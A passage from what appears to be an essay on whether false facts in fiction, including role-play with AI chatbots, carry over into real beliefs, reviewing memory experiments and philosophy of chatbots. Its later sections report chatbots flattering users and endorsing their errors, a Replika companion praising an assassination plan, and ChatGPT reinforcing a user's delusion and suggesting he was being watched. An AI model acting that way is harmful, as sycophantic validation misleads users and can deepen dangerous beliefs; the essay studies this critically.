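Neither of these explains how adults know that Santa Claus is fictional. A bearded man in a red coat is possible, and most people couldn't say who first told them about him. Gander and colleagues suggest that people store a direct link in memory between Santa Claus and the concept of fiction. People form such links automatically when they take in information they believe is invented, and the links affect how they treat it afterwards, which is why they don't plan trips to see unicorns. A reader can form the link for some parts of a story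 and not others. If the reader is distracted, the link may be weak or never form, and the reader may later mistake the fiction for fact.

People may rely more than they realize on how plausible a claim is to keep fiction and fact apart. In *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, Ford and Nadarevic (2025) examine a result from Vorms and colleagues, whose participants were told whether various statements were true or false. Participants later classified plausible statements more accurately when they were true than when they were false. One possible reason is that when people forget what they were told about a statement, they guess from how likely it sounds. Such guesses would help people reject implausible fiction, such as a flying broom, but would also lead them to accept false details that sound plausible.

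The three mechanisms are still mostly theoretical, but Gander and colleagues describe experiments that could test them. For example, if people use a direct link to fiction, they should be able to remember that something is fictional without remembering its source. Giving them a second task during recall should interfere with reasoning from content but not with the link.

Gander and colleagues' theory explains well why the user doesn't believe in the captain, but it doesn't predict that people would reject his mistake about the ocean. Reasoning from content won't catch the mistake, because the Atlantic is real and very large. The user may trace the remark to the captain through source monitoring, but the captain also says true things about the sea. The user has probably linked the captain and his voyage to fiction, but not the remark, which sounds like a fact about the real world. Gander and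 colleagues also hold that people take information to be factual unless something indicates otherwise, so the user could still believe the remark.

### Reasons to doubt

An unrealistic setting seems to give readers a reason to discount what a story says. In two experiments reported in *Amazing Stories*, Horton, Rapp and colleagues (2014) placed correct, false and neutral information in realistic or unrealistic stories, then gave participants a general-knowledge quiz. Participants used less of the misinformation after reading the unrealistic stories.

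A likely explanation is that a strange world is easier to keep separate in memory, because someone who recalls a claim along with dragons or a distant planet has a strong hint about where it came from. The standard experiment uses realistic stories, so its results may overstate how much people learn from fantasy. But the unrealistic settings reduced carry-over without eliminating it, and much role-play takes place in realistic or historical settings.

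An unreliable narrator can also give readers reason to doubt what a story says. In the first of three experiments on this question, participants rated their trust in dependable narrators at 4.83 out of 7 on average, against 3.61 for forgetful ones. They clearly noticed the difference, but it affected their quiz answers only modestly.

The effect also came mostly from one of the two stories. When the narrator was a medical student, participants repeated the careful student's errors in their answers 13.9 percentage points more often than the careless student's. In the other story, about an ocean voyage, the gap was only 2.8 points. The researchers noticed that the unreliable narrator was ignorant in the medical story but mainly odd in the voyage story. Readers may care more about whether a narrator knows the subject than about whether she seems sensible.

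For the second experiment, the researchers wrote a new story that focused on the narrator's knowledge. A full-page introduction asked readers to think about storytellers and described the narrator, Wanda, as either bright with an excellent memory or absent-minded and liable to invent details. Wanda reminded readers of this throughout the story. The forgetful Wanda, for example, was glad that her memory would let her forget "these useless facts". Fifty-two students each read one version.

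The 105 students in the third experiment had less opportunity to reflect. They read Wanda's story on a screen one line at a time and couldn't go back. They then judged statements such as "The world's largest ocean is the Atlantic" true or false as quickly as they could, taking just under three seconds on average.

The table shows the percentage of planted errors that participants repeated in the first two experiments, or judged true in the third. The last column shows each experiment's baseline, which is the rate after the neutral version in the first, after the accurate version in the second, and for false statements unrelated to the story in the third.

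| Experiment | Credible narrator | Unreliable narrator | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: quiz, 72 students | 40.6% | 32.3% | 4.6% |
| 2: quiz, 52 students | 53.4% | 39.4% | 2.2% |
| 3: true or false, 105 students | 70.9% | 57.6% | 41.9% |

In all three experiments, people accepted fewer errors from the narrator they had reason to distrust, but they did not learn fewer true facts from her. In the second experiment, participants who had read a false statement from the forgetful Wanda gave the correct answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the knowledgeable Wanda. Some of the forgetful Wanda's readers seem to have set aside her claim and relied on what they already knew. This is good evidence for selective trust, because readers who ignored everything an unreliable narrator said would have missed the true facts too.

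But the unreliable narrators still misled people a great deal. Distrust removed only about a quarter of the carry-over above the baseline in the first two experiments and nearly half in the third, although the third baseline is rougher because it comes from different statements. Students repeated almost 40% of the forgetful Wanda's errors even after an introduction that drew attention to her faults. In the third experiment, they also read lines containing false facts no more slowly than lines containing true ones. They would probably have slowed down if they were routinely catching the errors as they read.

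Readers took all the tests within minutes of reading, so the results don't show whether the distrust lasts. Marsh and Yang discuss why people come to trust information from sources they initially knew to be unreliable. A reader who remembers the fact but forgets that it came from Wanda would have no reason to discount it.

Readers in these experiments were also told about the narrator's faults, and they may not notice such faults as well on their own. Sparks and Rapp had people read accounts from informants whom a preface described as honest or dishonest. In three of four experiments, the informant's honesty made no difference to what readers inferred about the person the informant described. It mattered only when readers were told both to consider the informant's credibility and to make explicit judgments about the person described.

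Houts tried a subtler approach, letting narrators discredit themselves. Each story contained two early claims that were either true or absurd, such as that the Pilgrims had sailed on the *Titanic*, followed by a claim that the quiz tested. Among 128 students, hearing absurd claims first did not make people less likely to repeat a subtle error later, but it did make them worse at learning a true fact, lowering correct answers by almost 10 percentage points.

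The reverse happened with Wanda, whose readers discounted her errors and kept her true facts. The difference could be partly chance, since Houts had calculated that detecting this sort of effect reliably would take about 180 people. But how readers learn that a narrator is unreliable may also matter. Wanda's readers were told about her bad memory before she said anything about the world, whereas Houts's readers had to infer that the narrator was unreliable from the blunders.

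Researchers also disagree about which errors an unreliable narrator should lead people to reject. Foy, LoCasto and colleagues (2016), in *Would a madman have been so wise as this?*, argue that readers will probably accept a highly plausible claim from anyone, and that a source's credibility matters more when a claim is less plausible. The Wanda researchers expected the opposite, that her credibility would matter less, or not at all, for less plausible errors. In their experiments, it clearly mattered for errors as plausible as the one about the Atlantic.

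For the captain, this suggests that knowing from the start that he was ignorant about the sea would help the user somewhat. If he revealed his ignorance only through earlier mistakes, the user might be just as likely to believe him about the Atlantic.

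## The case that role-play with an AI differs from reading a story

A user who role-plays with the captain writes part of the scene and gets an answer to every line, whereas Wanda's readers couldn't ask her where she had learned about oceans or change her next line. Several philosophers and literary scholars think this interaction makes it harder for users to keep the fiction's false claims out of their real beliefs. But taking part also gives users some protection that readers lack, and the most relevant psychology experiments, which predate today's chatbots, don't clearly support either view.

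### Chatbots as props

Fictionalist philosophers hold that people who talk with a chatbot are playing a game of make-believe. They build on Walton's theory, in which a prop is an object that determines what the players should imagine. A prop doesn't need an author. Walton imagined cracks in a rock that happened to spell out a story about three bears, and argued that people could enjoy the story even after realizing nobody had written it.

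*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) treats a chatbot's output in much the same way. On most theories of language, the output is strictly meaningless, because nobody meant anything by it. But users who respond to it aren't confused, because they are imagining that a character has spoken.

Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by repeating patients' statements and asking stock questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that his secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum thought programs like this could induce delusions in normal people. Mallory finds that implausible. If the secretary had believed she was talking to a new kind of intelligent being, she would presumably have worried about switching the computer off at night. More likely, she wanted privacy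 while she typed about personal matters.

The philosopher Tom Roberts makes a similar point about today's users in a 2026 paper, which the University of Exeter's *"Fictional" chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* summarizes. People confide in chatbots for months but have few qualms about resetting them or wiping their memory. This behavior is more useful evidence than the remarks about chatbot boyfriends and romance novels, which only show how a few users describe themselves.

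Mallory also distinguishes two reasons for playing. Readers of Sherlock Holmes care about Baker Street because of what happens there in the stories. But someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines a boot to find a real town. Mallory thinks that asking Siri when a film starts is like using the boot. The user pretends that Siri has answered, then uses the answer outside the game.

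If Mallory is right, chatbot users regularly take claims from make-believe as true, and they often should, since that is how they learn train times and capital cities. Knowing that a conversation is make-believe is therefore a poor warning against believing what the chatbot says. The user who role-played with the captain may have asked the same chatbot for help with geography an hour earlier, in the same text box. If both conversations were make-believe, the user can only tell which claims to keep by remembering what they were using the chatbot for when each one came up.

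The user may even have a reason to trust the captain. Mallory notes that Holmes's knowledge of London depended on what Conan Doyle knew. The captain's knowledge of the sea likewise depends on the language model, which also answers the user's sincere questions. A user who has found those answers reliable might reasonably expect the captain to be right about the sea, but the model may be playing a captain who gets things wrong.

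Other philosophers dispute fictionalism. *Chatting with Bots* argues that it doesn't adequately explain why some chatbot output seems to count as assertion, and proposes a category of "proto-assertion", based on how the ability to assert develops. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, accept that the theory offers insights but argue that it doesn't resolve ethical worries about chatbots, such as emotional dependency and delusion. Mallory also grants that some users really are deluded. These disputes matter less for carry-over, which can happen even when the user knows the captain is invented.

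### A prop that responds

Voinea and colleagues argue that a chatbot differs from a novel as a prop for imagination because it responds to the user. Dostoevsky settled the facts about Prince Myshkin, and readers can't change them. In role-play, the user tells the chatbot what to imagine and imagines what its replies describe, so the two produce the fiction together. The woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend chose his personality and told him facts about her life. The chatbot then added that he had two other lovers.

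In role-play, the claims about the real world that come up depend on what the user asks, whereas a novelist chooses them in advance for every reader and an editor may check them. A user who asks how the story's captain finds his position at sea will get an explanation of navigation that nobody has checked and perhaps nobody else will ever read. Because the user wanted to know, they may also pay more attention to it than to a passing detail in a novel.

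Roberts warns that AI characters can also talk about current headlines, sports scores and polls, and give opinions on them. The characters may seem "friendly and convincing, even if they are unreliable", and so persuade users of things that are false or unethical. The abstract of Roberts's paper, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, describes these fictions as "self-involving" and able to blend the real world with the imaginary.

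Roberts presents this as a danger without measuring it, but the experiments on checking give some reason to take it seriously. Richter and colleagues found that people rejected false statements easily only when they already knew the subject well. Most adults have at least seen a map of the oceans, but if the captain complains about a tax that the user's city supposedly introduced last week, the user may know nothing that contradicts him.

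Voinea and colleagues add that chatbot fiction has weaker boundaries. A novel has chapters and an ending, which give readers a chance to reflect, while a role-play can continue all day on a screen that looks just like a text conversation with a friend. They call this "leaky" fiction and attribute it to deliberate design. Weaker boundaries could well make users more attached to a character. Their effect on factual errors is less clear, since participants in the standard experiment repeated errors from the stories even after finishing them and doing something else, so having a boundary didn't make them check what they had read.

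### A partner who agrees

The errors in a printed story come from its author, but in a role-play the user can introduce them too. Suppose the user's character boasts of having crossed "the Atlantic, the widest ocean on earth", and the captain, played by the AI, replies that no sailor has seen a wider one. The user already held the false belief, and now a character with long experience at sea has confirmed it. A novel can't respond to each reader's own mistakes in this way.

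*Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) explains why such agreement might matter, starting from the idea that people spread their thinking across tools and other people. A forgetful man may rely on a notebook for addresses, and a long-married couple may piece together memories of a holiday that neither could recall alone. If both spouses have the same detail wrong, each one's agreement makes the other surer of it.

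Osler argues that a chatbot can serve as both the notebook and the spouse. It stores and supplies information, but users also experience it as a "quasi-Other", a conversational partner whose agreement feels like confirmation from another person. This can happen even when they know the chatbot isn't a person.

Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow in 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told his Replika companion, Sarai, that he was an assassin, and the chatbot praised him and called his plan wise. Chail was suffering from psychosis and sincerely believed he was a Sith, a villain from *Star Wars*, so he wasn't engaging with fiction he knew was invented. His case is therefore poor evidence about ordinary role-play, although it illustrates how a chatbot can support an error that began with the user.

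In *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026) call this pattern of agreement "affirmative narration", a way of telling stories. They compare it to the "yes, and" rule of improvised theater, in which actors accept whatever a partner offers and build on it. Improvisers also develop a scene through resistance and tension, but Roine and colleagues argue that chatbots validate the user at every stage, which they call "yes, and yes". Chatbots also draw on familiar plots that give the user a flattering part, such as the lone inventor.

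Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent three weeks in 2025 talking with ChatGPT and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He named the chatbot Lawrence, after the British butler he thought it resembled. When he pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, it cited Michael Faraday and Leonardo da Vinci. He asked about practical uses, and it produced simulations in which his mathematics broke standard encryption. After the authorities ignored his warnings, it told him that a security agency was probably watching him.

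Roine and colleagues closely read a few dramatic transcripts, so they can't show how common this is. They also acknowledge that Brooks now campaigns on the issue and has probably selected which parts to publish. Most of the users they discuss, including Brooks, did not think they were role-playing. Brooks doubted the discovery several times but came to believe it was real, whereas the captain's user knows the voyage is invented. Agreement may do less harm when the user regards it as part of a game.

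Roine and colleagues also borrow the term "bleed" from live-action role-playing, where it means that a character's feelings, thoughts or behavior spill over into the player's own life. Players know they are playing, yet they have developed safety procedures to deal with bleed. This is good evidence that a game can still affect people who know it is a game, but most of the worry about bleed concerns emotions, and a player who goes home sad about a comrade's death in the game hasn't necessarily learned anything false.

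### Experiments on taking part

Psychologists have studied whether people come to believe things they say, invent or imagine at someone else's request. These experiments are closer to role-play than reading is, although each differs from role-play in important ways.

In 1954, Irving Janis and Bert King had students take turns giving a talk from a prepared outline while the others listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers' opinions moved further toward the position in the talk than the listeners' did. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, summarize this study and a 1956 follow-up as showing that people who have to improvise a speech they disagree with move toward its position, and more so than people who only hear it. Janis and King thought the speakers persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. People may also trust an argument more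 if they came up with it, or choose the arguments they find convincing.

Some role-play closely resembles this. If the user plays a ship's doctor who must convince the captain that scurvy is contagious, they have to invent reasons for a false claim about the real world. But when the captain makes the claim and the user only answers "Aye, sir", the user is more like the listeners. The study suggests that users should worry at least as much about the arguments they write themselves as about what the chatbot tells them.

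Festinger and Carlsmith's own experiment suggests that telling a lie changes people's beliefs less when they have a good reason to tell it. They had 71 students spend an hour on extremely dull tasks, then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that the tasks were enjoyable. When the students later rated the tasks from −5 to +5, those who received $1 gave an average of 1.35, compared with −0.05 for those who received $20 and −0.45 for those who had not told the lie. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while students who received only $1 resolved the conflict between what they had said and what they thought by deciding that the tasks had been fairly enjoyable.

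A game is also a good reason for saying things one doesn't believe, so this theory predicts that a user who plays the misguided doctor will hardly change their mind, like the students who were paid $20. Janis and King's explanation predicts more change, because the user still has to think up the arguments, whatever their reason for doing so. Experimenters could test the two theories by asking people to argue for a false claim either inside or outside a story.

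Chrobak and Zaragoza (2008), in *Inventing stories*, showed participants a film clip, then pressed them to describe events that were not in it. The participants strongly resisted, and when tested a week later, few had developed false memories of the events. But when they described the film freely after eight weeks, they included the events they had invented nearly half of the time.

An earlier study, *Interviewing Witnesses* (Zaragoza, Payment and colleagues, 2001), tested the effect of agreement in two experiments. Adults watched a video and then had to answer questions about things they had not seen. The interviewer told them that some of their made-up answers were correct and responded to the rest with a neutral "O.K." A week later, participants had false memories of things they had knowingly invented, more often when the interviewer had confirmed the answer.

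This is the closest experimental parallel to affirmative narration, since in both, one person invents something and a partner approves of it. But the interviewer was supposedly an authority on a real video, and "correct" meant that the event had happened in it. When the captain welcomes the user's tale about a sea monster, he approves of it only as part of the story, and the user has no real voyage to confuse it with.

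The parallel is much closer when the role-play is about something real. Some teenagers use chatbots to rehearse conversations with a parent, and other users may act out a past quarrel. If a user invents a cruel remark for their father and the chatbot builds the scene around it, the user might later struggle to remember whether he said it. The same could happen with a historical event the user has read about and then acted out. The gap between one week and eight also means a test given right after the role-play could miss the effect.

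Imagining an event can make people more confident that it happened, an effect psychologists call imagination inflation. In a 1996 study, Maryanne Garry and colleagues asked people how likely it was that various things had happened to them as children, and two weeks later had them imagine some of these events. Of those who imagined breaking a window with their hand, 24% became more confident that it had happened, compared with 12% of those who did not imagine it.

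These participants knew they were imagining, as role-players do, and a vivid scene with a chatbot probably involves more imagining than the study's brief exercise. But the study was about people's own childhoods, where a faint image can easily be mistaken for a memory. Picturing a storm on the Atlantic doesn't create anything like a memory of learning the ocean's size. Imagination inflation is therefore a better guide to role-play about the user's own life than to errors in general knowledge.

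*Time to rewrite your autobiography?* (Wade and Laney, 2008) describes stronger ways of planting memories, such as repeated suggestive interviews about a childhood balloon ride that never happened. Those studies are less like role-play because the participants thought the interviewer was asking about a real event.

### Why taking part might protect users

The user steers the story. If the captain says the Atlantic is the largest ocean and the user's character answers, "Surely the Pacific, sir", the chatbot will probably write a captain who concedes the point, and the user will have practiced the right answer. Chatbots' readiness to agree is dangerous when the user is wrong, but it helps here, though only if the user notices the mistake.

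Users also have to read each reply closely enough to answer it, but the effect of this attention is hard to predict. Fazio and colleagues found that people learned more errors from a story when a letter-filling task made them attend to its individual words. A role-player who is thinking about what to write next may attend to the plot instead and could miss the remark about the ocean.

A more distinctive advantage of role-play is that the user can step outside the story and ask the AI whether something is true, though how they ask seems to matter. A novel's reader has to look it up elsewhere. Roine and colleagues discuss a two-hour conversation in 2023 between the journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Roose asked who had trained it, and it answered Alice, Bob and Carol, names that textbooks often use in examples. When he asked for their surnames, it gave those too. Later the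 chatbot declared its love for him and kept returning to the subject until he asked it to go back to search mode and help him buy a rake. Its next reply was businesslike.

So the AI may stay in character when a user asks the captain a question, but drop the role when the user plainly asks for a fact. Brooks repeatedly asked Lawrence for reassurance that his discovery was real, and Lawrence stayed in character. Brooks stopped believing in the discovery after consulting a different chatbot, Google's Gemini. Even a reliable answer would help only users who think to ask, and the captain's remark gives them no reason to.

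Finally, role-play keeps reminding users that it is a game. They write lines for an invented character, put actions in italics, and may see a notice about fiction beside the text box, while a reader absorbed in a novel may go an hour without any such reminder. The reminders should make it easier for users to remember later that the claim about the Atlantic came from the captain.

But the reminders won't stop a user from remembering the captain and trusting him anyway. In Green and Brock's ice-floe experiment, nearly everyone in the fiction group remembered the label, but the story still influenced them.

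### What a fair comparison would need

To learn whether role-play causes more carry-over than print, researchers would have to expose role-players and readers to the same errors. This is difficult because role-players can change the subject. If a role-player asks the captain about his childhood, the captain may never mention an ocean. And if the chatbot improvises its own errors, role-players may encounter more errors than readers do, or less plausible ones.

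Researchers could instruct the chatbot to include certain sentences word for word, then give each transcript to another person to read as a story. The player and the reader would see the same claims in the same order, from the same captain. The player would probably spend longer on the claims, since writing takes time, so the researchers would need to match the time spent or allow for it in the analysis.

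Another option is to limit how far the plot can stray. *DIARYPLAY* (Xu, Cha and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns a written story into a scene in which the audience plays the main character. Players can wander off and talk to other characters, but the system keeps the story within the author's plot. In a study, 16 participants still understood the author's main story despite these detours. Xu and colleagues designed the system for sharing everyday experiences and did not test factual beliefs, but researchers could use a similar system to plant an error at a point that every player reaches.

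Both groups would need equally prominent reminders that the story is fiction, because otherwise the experiment would partly measure the effect of the reminders. They would also need the accurate, neutral and misleading versions of each sentence, the same delay before the quiz, and the same instruction not to guess.

Researchers should separately vary some of the features that make role-play distinctive. Letting only some players step out of the story to ask questions would show how much this protects them in practice. Researchers could also compare a captain who endorses players' mistakes with one who lets them pass without comment. For that, they would need to give the quiz before the role-play as well as after it, to find out which mistakes players already believed. A first quiz might put players on their guard, so some should skip it.

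## Whether knowing the right answer protects a reader

A quiz before the role-play would also show which players already knew the right answers, but psychologists disagree about how much that knowledge would help them. Some think errors from fiction mostly fill gaps in knowledge. A player who doesn't know which ocean is the largest picks up "the Atlantic" from the captain because they remember no other answer, while a player who knows it is the Pacific notices the mistake or ignores it. Others think the captain's remark can also displace the right answer, so that someone who wrote "the Pacific" in one quiz writes "the Atlantic" in the next.

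If knowing the right answer protects readers, people need to worry only about subjects they don't know, and a history teacher could safely role-play at a Tudor court. Experiments by Richter and colleagues suggest this is so, since students easily rejected false statements about familiar matters. Fazio, Marsh and their co-workers hold that readers can pick up false beliefs even about subjects they know. The standard experiment can't easily settle the dispute because it uses the neutral stories to estimate what people know on average, and doesn't identify which readers knew which facts.

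### A quiz two weeks earlier

The most direct test is *Creating illusions of knowledge*, by Fazio, Barber, Rajaram, Ornstein and Marsh. Participants took a general-knowledge quiz and rated their confidence in each answer. Two weeks later, they read stories that contained errors about the same facts, such as that Franklin invented the light bulb, and then took the quiz again. According to a description for general readers in The Conversation, there were two stories, and the researchers warned participants that these might contain false information.

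Participants repeated the stories' errors when answering questions they had answered correctly two weeks before, even those they had been most confident about. The stories increased how often participants gave the planted errors by about as much for facts they had known as for facts they hadn't.

Forgetting could explain a lower score on the second quiz, but a person who has forgotten Edison has no particular reason to write "Franklin". Some people may have guessed correctly on the first quiz, but that is unlikely for the answers they were surest of.

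This result seems to conflict with the experiment on 72 undergraduates described earlier, in which most of the extra errors replaced blanks and other mistakes. But those students had few correct answers to lose, since they answered only 30.6% of the questions correctly even after the neutral version. The misleading version lowered that score by about 9 percentage points, or about 31% of the correct answers they would otherwise have given.

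If all of those lost answers became planted errors, the rest of the 32-point rise in planted errors came from the 69.4% of questions that students would have missed anyway, and equals about 32% of those questions. By this rough calculation, a misleading sentence led students to give the planted error about three times in ten whether or not they knew the fact, which is what one would expect from the 2013 study. The calculation relies on averages because nobody tested these students beforehand, and if some of the lost answers became blanks, knowledge protected students slightly more than it suggests. Still, it explains how both sides can find support in the same figures. Most planted errors do occur on questions students would have missed anyway, but that may be only because most people taking a hard quiz don't know most of the answers.

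Confidence matters in a different way when someone openly contradicts a person's answer. In *Memory and truth*, Metcalfe and Eich ran five experiments in which people answered general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence, and received true or false feedback. People who had made a mistake remembered the correction better if they had been confident, perhaps because it surprised them. But confidence did not help people remember false feedback on answers they had gotten right, though it should have if surprise were all that mattered. So people treat false corrections somewhat differently from true ones, but this doesn't show that they resist the false ones. The experiments also differ from fiction, where characters rarely tell readers that they are wrong.

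### Fresh knowledge

Participants in these story experiments may still have known the right answers but not thought of them while reading. Mullet, Umanath and Marsh (2014), in *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors*, tested whether making the answers easier to recall would help.

In one experiment, participants studied general-knowledge questions with the correct answers, either a few minutes or a week before they read stories that contradicted those answers. Studying the answers a few minutes before the stories protected participants from repeating the stories' errors in a later quiz.

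In two further experiments, participants instead had to recall the answers, again either a few minutes or a week in advance, but this did not protect them. Someone who had recalled "the Pacific" unaided minutes earlier could still learn "the Atlantic" from the story.

That is odd, because recalling a fact usually makes it easier to recall again. If having the right answer fresh in memory were enough to protect readers, both methods should have worked. Mullet and colleagues suggest that retrieving knowledge might even help people take in misinformation on the same subject. One possible reason is that a quiz leaves people unsure whether they were right, so when a story mentions the largest ocean a few minutes later, they may take that as the answer. A reader who has just seen "Pacific" on an answer sheet would be less unsure, and would have a more reliable source than the captain in the story.

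If retrieval does have this effect, the first quiz in the 2013 study may have made participants more receptive to the errors. The study would then overstate how easily stories displace knowledge in ordinary reading. However, two weeks is a long time for such an effect to last. The same problem could affect any role-play experiment that starts with a quiz.

These results suggest that knowledge must be very easy to recall to protect a reader. People have not recently learned or checked most of what they know about oceans or inventors, and a user who last studied geography at school is in a much weaker position than the participants, who had just read the answers.

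### Overlooking errors one could correct

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", although many of them know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated it in 1981, and Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) review their results in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*. Participants gave answers like "two" 52.3% of the time, even though they had the knowledge they needed and knew that some of the questions might be unanswerable.

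The rate fell to 26.5% when participants instead judged whether a statement was true or false and the statement began with Moses's name, which drew attention to the error. The illusion disappeared when the experimenters replaced Moses with Nixon. An error is therefore easiest to miss when it is close in meaning to the truth and the sentence draws attention to something else, as in the captain's sentence, which is mainly about where he longs to sail.

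Speckmann and Unkelbach measured how much knowledge helps. In one of their experiments, 200 people answered 40 multiple-choice questions online, half of which contained an error like the one about Moses. Every question included the option "This question can't be answered in this form". Participants then answered direct questions about the same facts, such as which biblical figure took the animals onto the Ark. They had fallen for about 54% of the faulty questions overall, and for 52% of those where they later showed that they knew the fact.

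Carelessness isn't the main explanation either. In another experiment, some students earned 30 cents for each correct response and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, for a bonus of up to 12 euros. They still fell for an average of 8.05 of the 20 faulty questions, compared with 9.58 for students with no money at stake.

People may also notice the error but politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. Reder and Kusbit tested this by asking some people to take questions literally and others to overlook small mistakes. If people noticed the mistakes anyway, the literal task should have been easier, since it didn't require ignoring them. But people were faster and more accurate when they could overlook mistakes. Reder and Cleeremans concluded that people normally compare a sentence with only part of what they know and accept it if enough of it matches.

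Knowing the right answer may fail to protect readers even if they routinely check what they read. *More than true or false* (Abendroth and Richter, 2026) describes a model in which a sentence automatically brings related knowledge to mind only if the two overlap strongly enough. A mention of the Atlantic may bring to mind only that it is a very large ocean, so the reader may miss a false claim about it. On this account, readers often check what they read against the wrong part of what they know.

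What people believe can also interfere with what they know. Abendroth and Richter asked participants to judge claims about scientific controversies, including the false claim that German biomass could already meet all of Germany's demand for fuel. Participants misjudged false claims more often when the claims fitted their beliefs. Similarly, in a spelling task like the one Richter and colleagues had used, participants were slower to say "yes" after false claims that went against their beliefs, but not detectably slower after false claims that agreed with them. A final experiment with 226 people reproduced both results after accounting for prior knowledge. Someone who favours biofuels could therefore know enough to reject the claim about German biomass and still fail to notice that it is false when it appears in a story.

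Expertise seems to give readers some protection against errors in their own field. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) gave graduate students in biology and history questions from both fields and told them to watch for errors. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil (they were searching for gold). The students missed fewer errors in their own field than in the other, and were less likely to repeat them later.

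But the students still missed some errors, even when the experimenters bolded and underlined them. They probably hadn't skipped those words. Cantor and Marsh conclude that even experts sometimes judge truth by a shortcut instead of retrieving the relevant fact. These students were also looking for mistakes, which people reading a novel or playing a scene normally aren't.

Readers of stories do no better when they look for errors. In one experiment, participants judged whether each sentence of a story contained an error. They caught about 30% of the errors, although they knew enough to catch at least 70%, according to an article republished by Brewminate.

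### When a falsehood sounds familiar

In the Moses illusion, people miss errors while reading. Knowledge can also fail to protect them later, when they see the false claim again and have to judge it. One reason is the illusory truth effect, the tendency for repeated statements to seem truer. Researchers usually measure it by having people read a set of statements, then rate the truth of some of those statements mixed with new ones.

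Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. The usual explanation is fluency: a statement is easier to process the second time, and people mistake this ease for a sign that it is true. Another explanation is that repetition strengthens the connections in memory between the things a statement mentions, so that "Atlantic" and "largest ocean" seem to belong together.

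Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew better. They established what participants knew from published norms on how many people know each fact and from a knowledge check after the experiment. They called the effect "knowledge neglect", the failure to rely on stored knowledge when a statement is easy to process. Researchers had long supposed that knowledge would remove the effect of repetition, and most experiments on it use statements that participants are unlikely to know the truth about.

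They then compared two models of how people make these judgments. In one, people judge by fluency first and turn to their knowledge only when they don't rely on fluency. In the other, they search their knowledge first and use fluency only if they find nothing. The fluency-first model fitted the data better, which suggested that people often don't consult what they know.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges that inference. It refined both models and reanalysed existing data, and the two models performed about equally well. The earlier comparison is therefore weak evidence that fluency comes first. Even under a knowledge-first model, repetition could affect people who know the answer, because a search of memory can fail. Someone can know that the Pacific is the largest ocean and not think of it in the few seconds they spend on a rating.

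Trying harder may not stop repetition from making false claims seem truer. In *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect*, a cue meant to motivate participants did not change the effect of repetition, even when they had relevant knowledge they could access.

Knowledge neglect is weaker evidence than the 2013 quiz for the claim that a falsehood can displace the right answer, because people who know the answer can still get it right on a quiz even if their truth rating changes slightly.

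### How much protection, and for whom

A story's errors can mislead readers who know the right answer, as well as fill gaps in what readers know. People who have answered a question correctly and confidently can still give the story's wrong answer two weeks later. Having the right answer in memory seems to provide little or no protection against plausible errors mentioned in passing. The best evidence for this is a single study that began with a quiz, so the protection may be somewhat greater in everyday reading.

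The gap-filling view is closer to right about knowledge that comes to mind as soon as someone reads the false sentence. That explains why people easily reject blatant errors and why studying the answers just beforehand helps. Expertise gives partial protection, but Cantor and Marsh measured this with trivia questions, so we don't know how much it would help a historian absorbed in a historical novel. The historian would know more than most readers but have much less reason to look for mistakes.

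These experiments don't cover what happens when a user corrects an error during role-play. Mullet and colleagues had people retrieve the right answer before they met the error, whereas a user who corrects the captain retrieves it afterwards, with the error still in front of them. That could protect the user much better than a quiz beforehand, but to find out, researchers would have to compare users who correct the captain with users who know the answer and don't correct him.

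## Whether a repeated error is a belief, and how long it lasts

A user who tells the captain that the Pacific is larger fairly clearly believes it, but it is less clear whether someone who writes "the Atlantic" in a quiz believes that answer. Most of the quizzes described so far came within minutes of the story, and a skeptic can explain the wrong answers without any change in belief. Participants may just write down whatever comes to mind first, or they may assume that the experimenter wants answers based on the story, as in a school comprehension test.

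The first explanation fits what psychologists know about reading. *The Consequences of Reading Inaccurate Information* describes people's reliance on false statements as a predictable result of the routine processes they use to remember, understand and solve problems. People can rely on a false statement in this way without coming to believe it.

The instructions count against both explanations, though not decisively. People can sincerely try not to guess, or to judge statements by what is true in the real world, and still give the first answer they think of, especially if they respond within about three seconds, as some of Wanda's readers did. (Some deepfake experiments raise a similar doubt, because participants may be answering about the video rather than the world.)

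### Belief, acceptance and alief

Philosophers distinguish several states of mind that could produce the same quiz answer. According to Gendler's *Alief and Belief* (2008), people who believe something will say so when asked directly, bet on it, draw conclusions from it, and generally act as if it were true. By this standard, the user believes the captain if they would bet on the Atlantic after the game ends.

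A user could instead accept the claim only for the purposes of the story. The philosopher David Velleman uses "accepting" broadly, for regarding something as true in some way, whether by believing, imagining or pretending. Michael Bratman uses it for taking something for granted in a particular context, whether or not one believes it. For example, a builder may plan around the highest cost estimate without thinking it is right. Similarly, a user who replies "Then the largest ocean awaits us, sir" has accepted the captain's claim to keep the scene going. A participant who treats the quiz as part of the same exercise might write "the Atlantic" without believing it.

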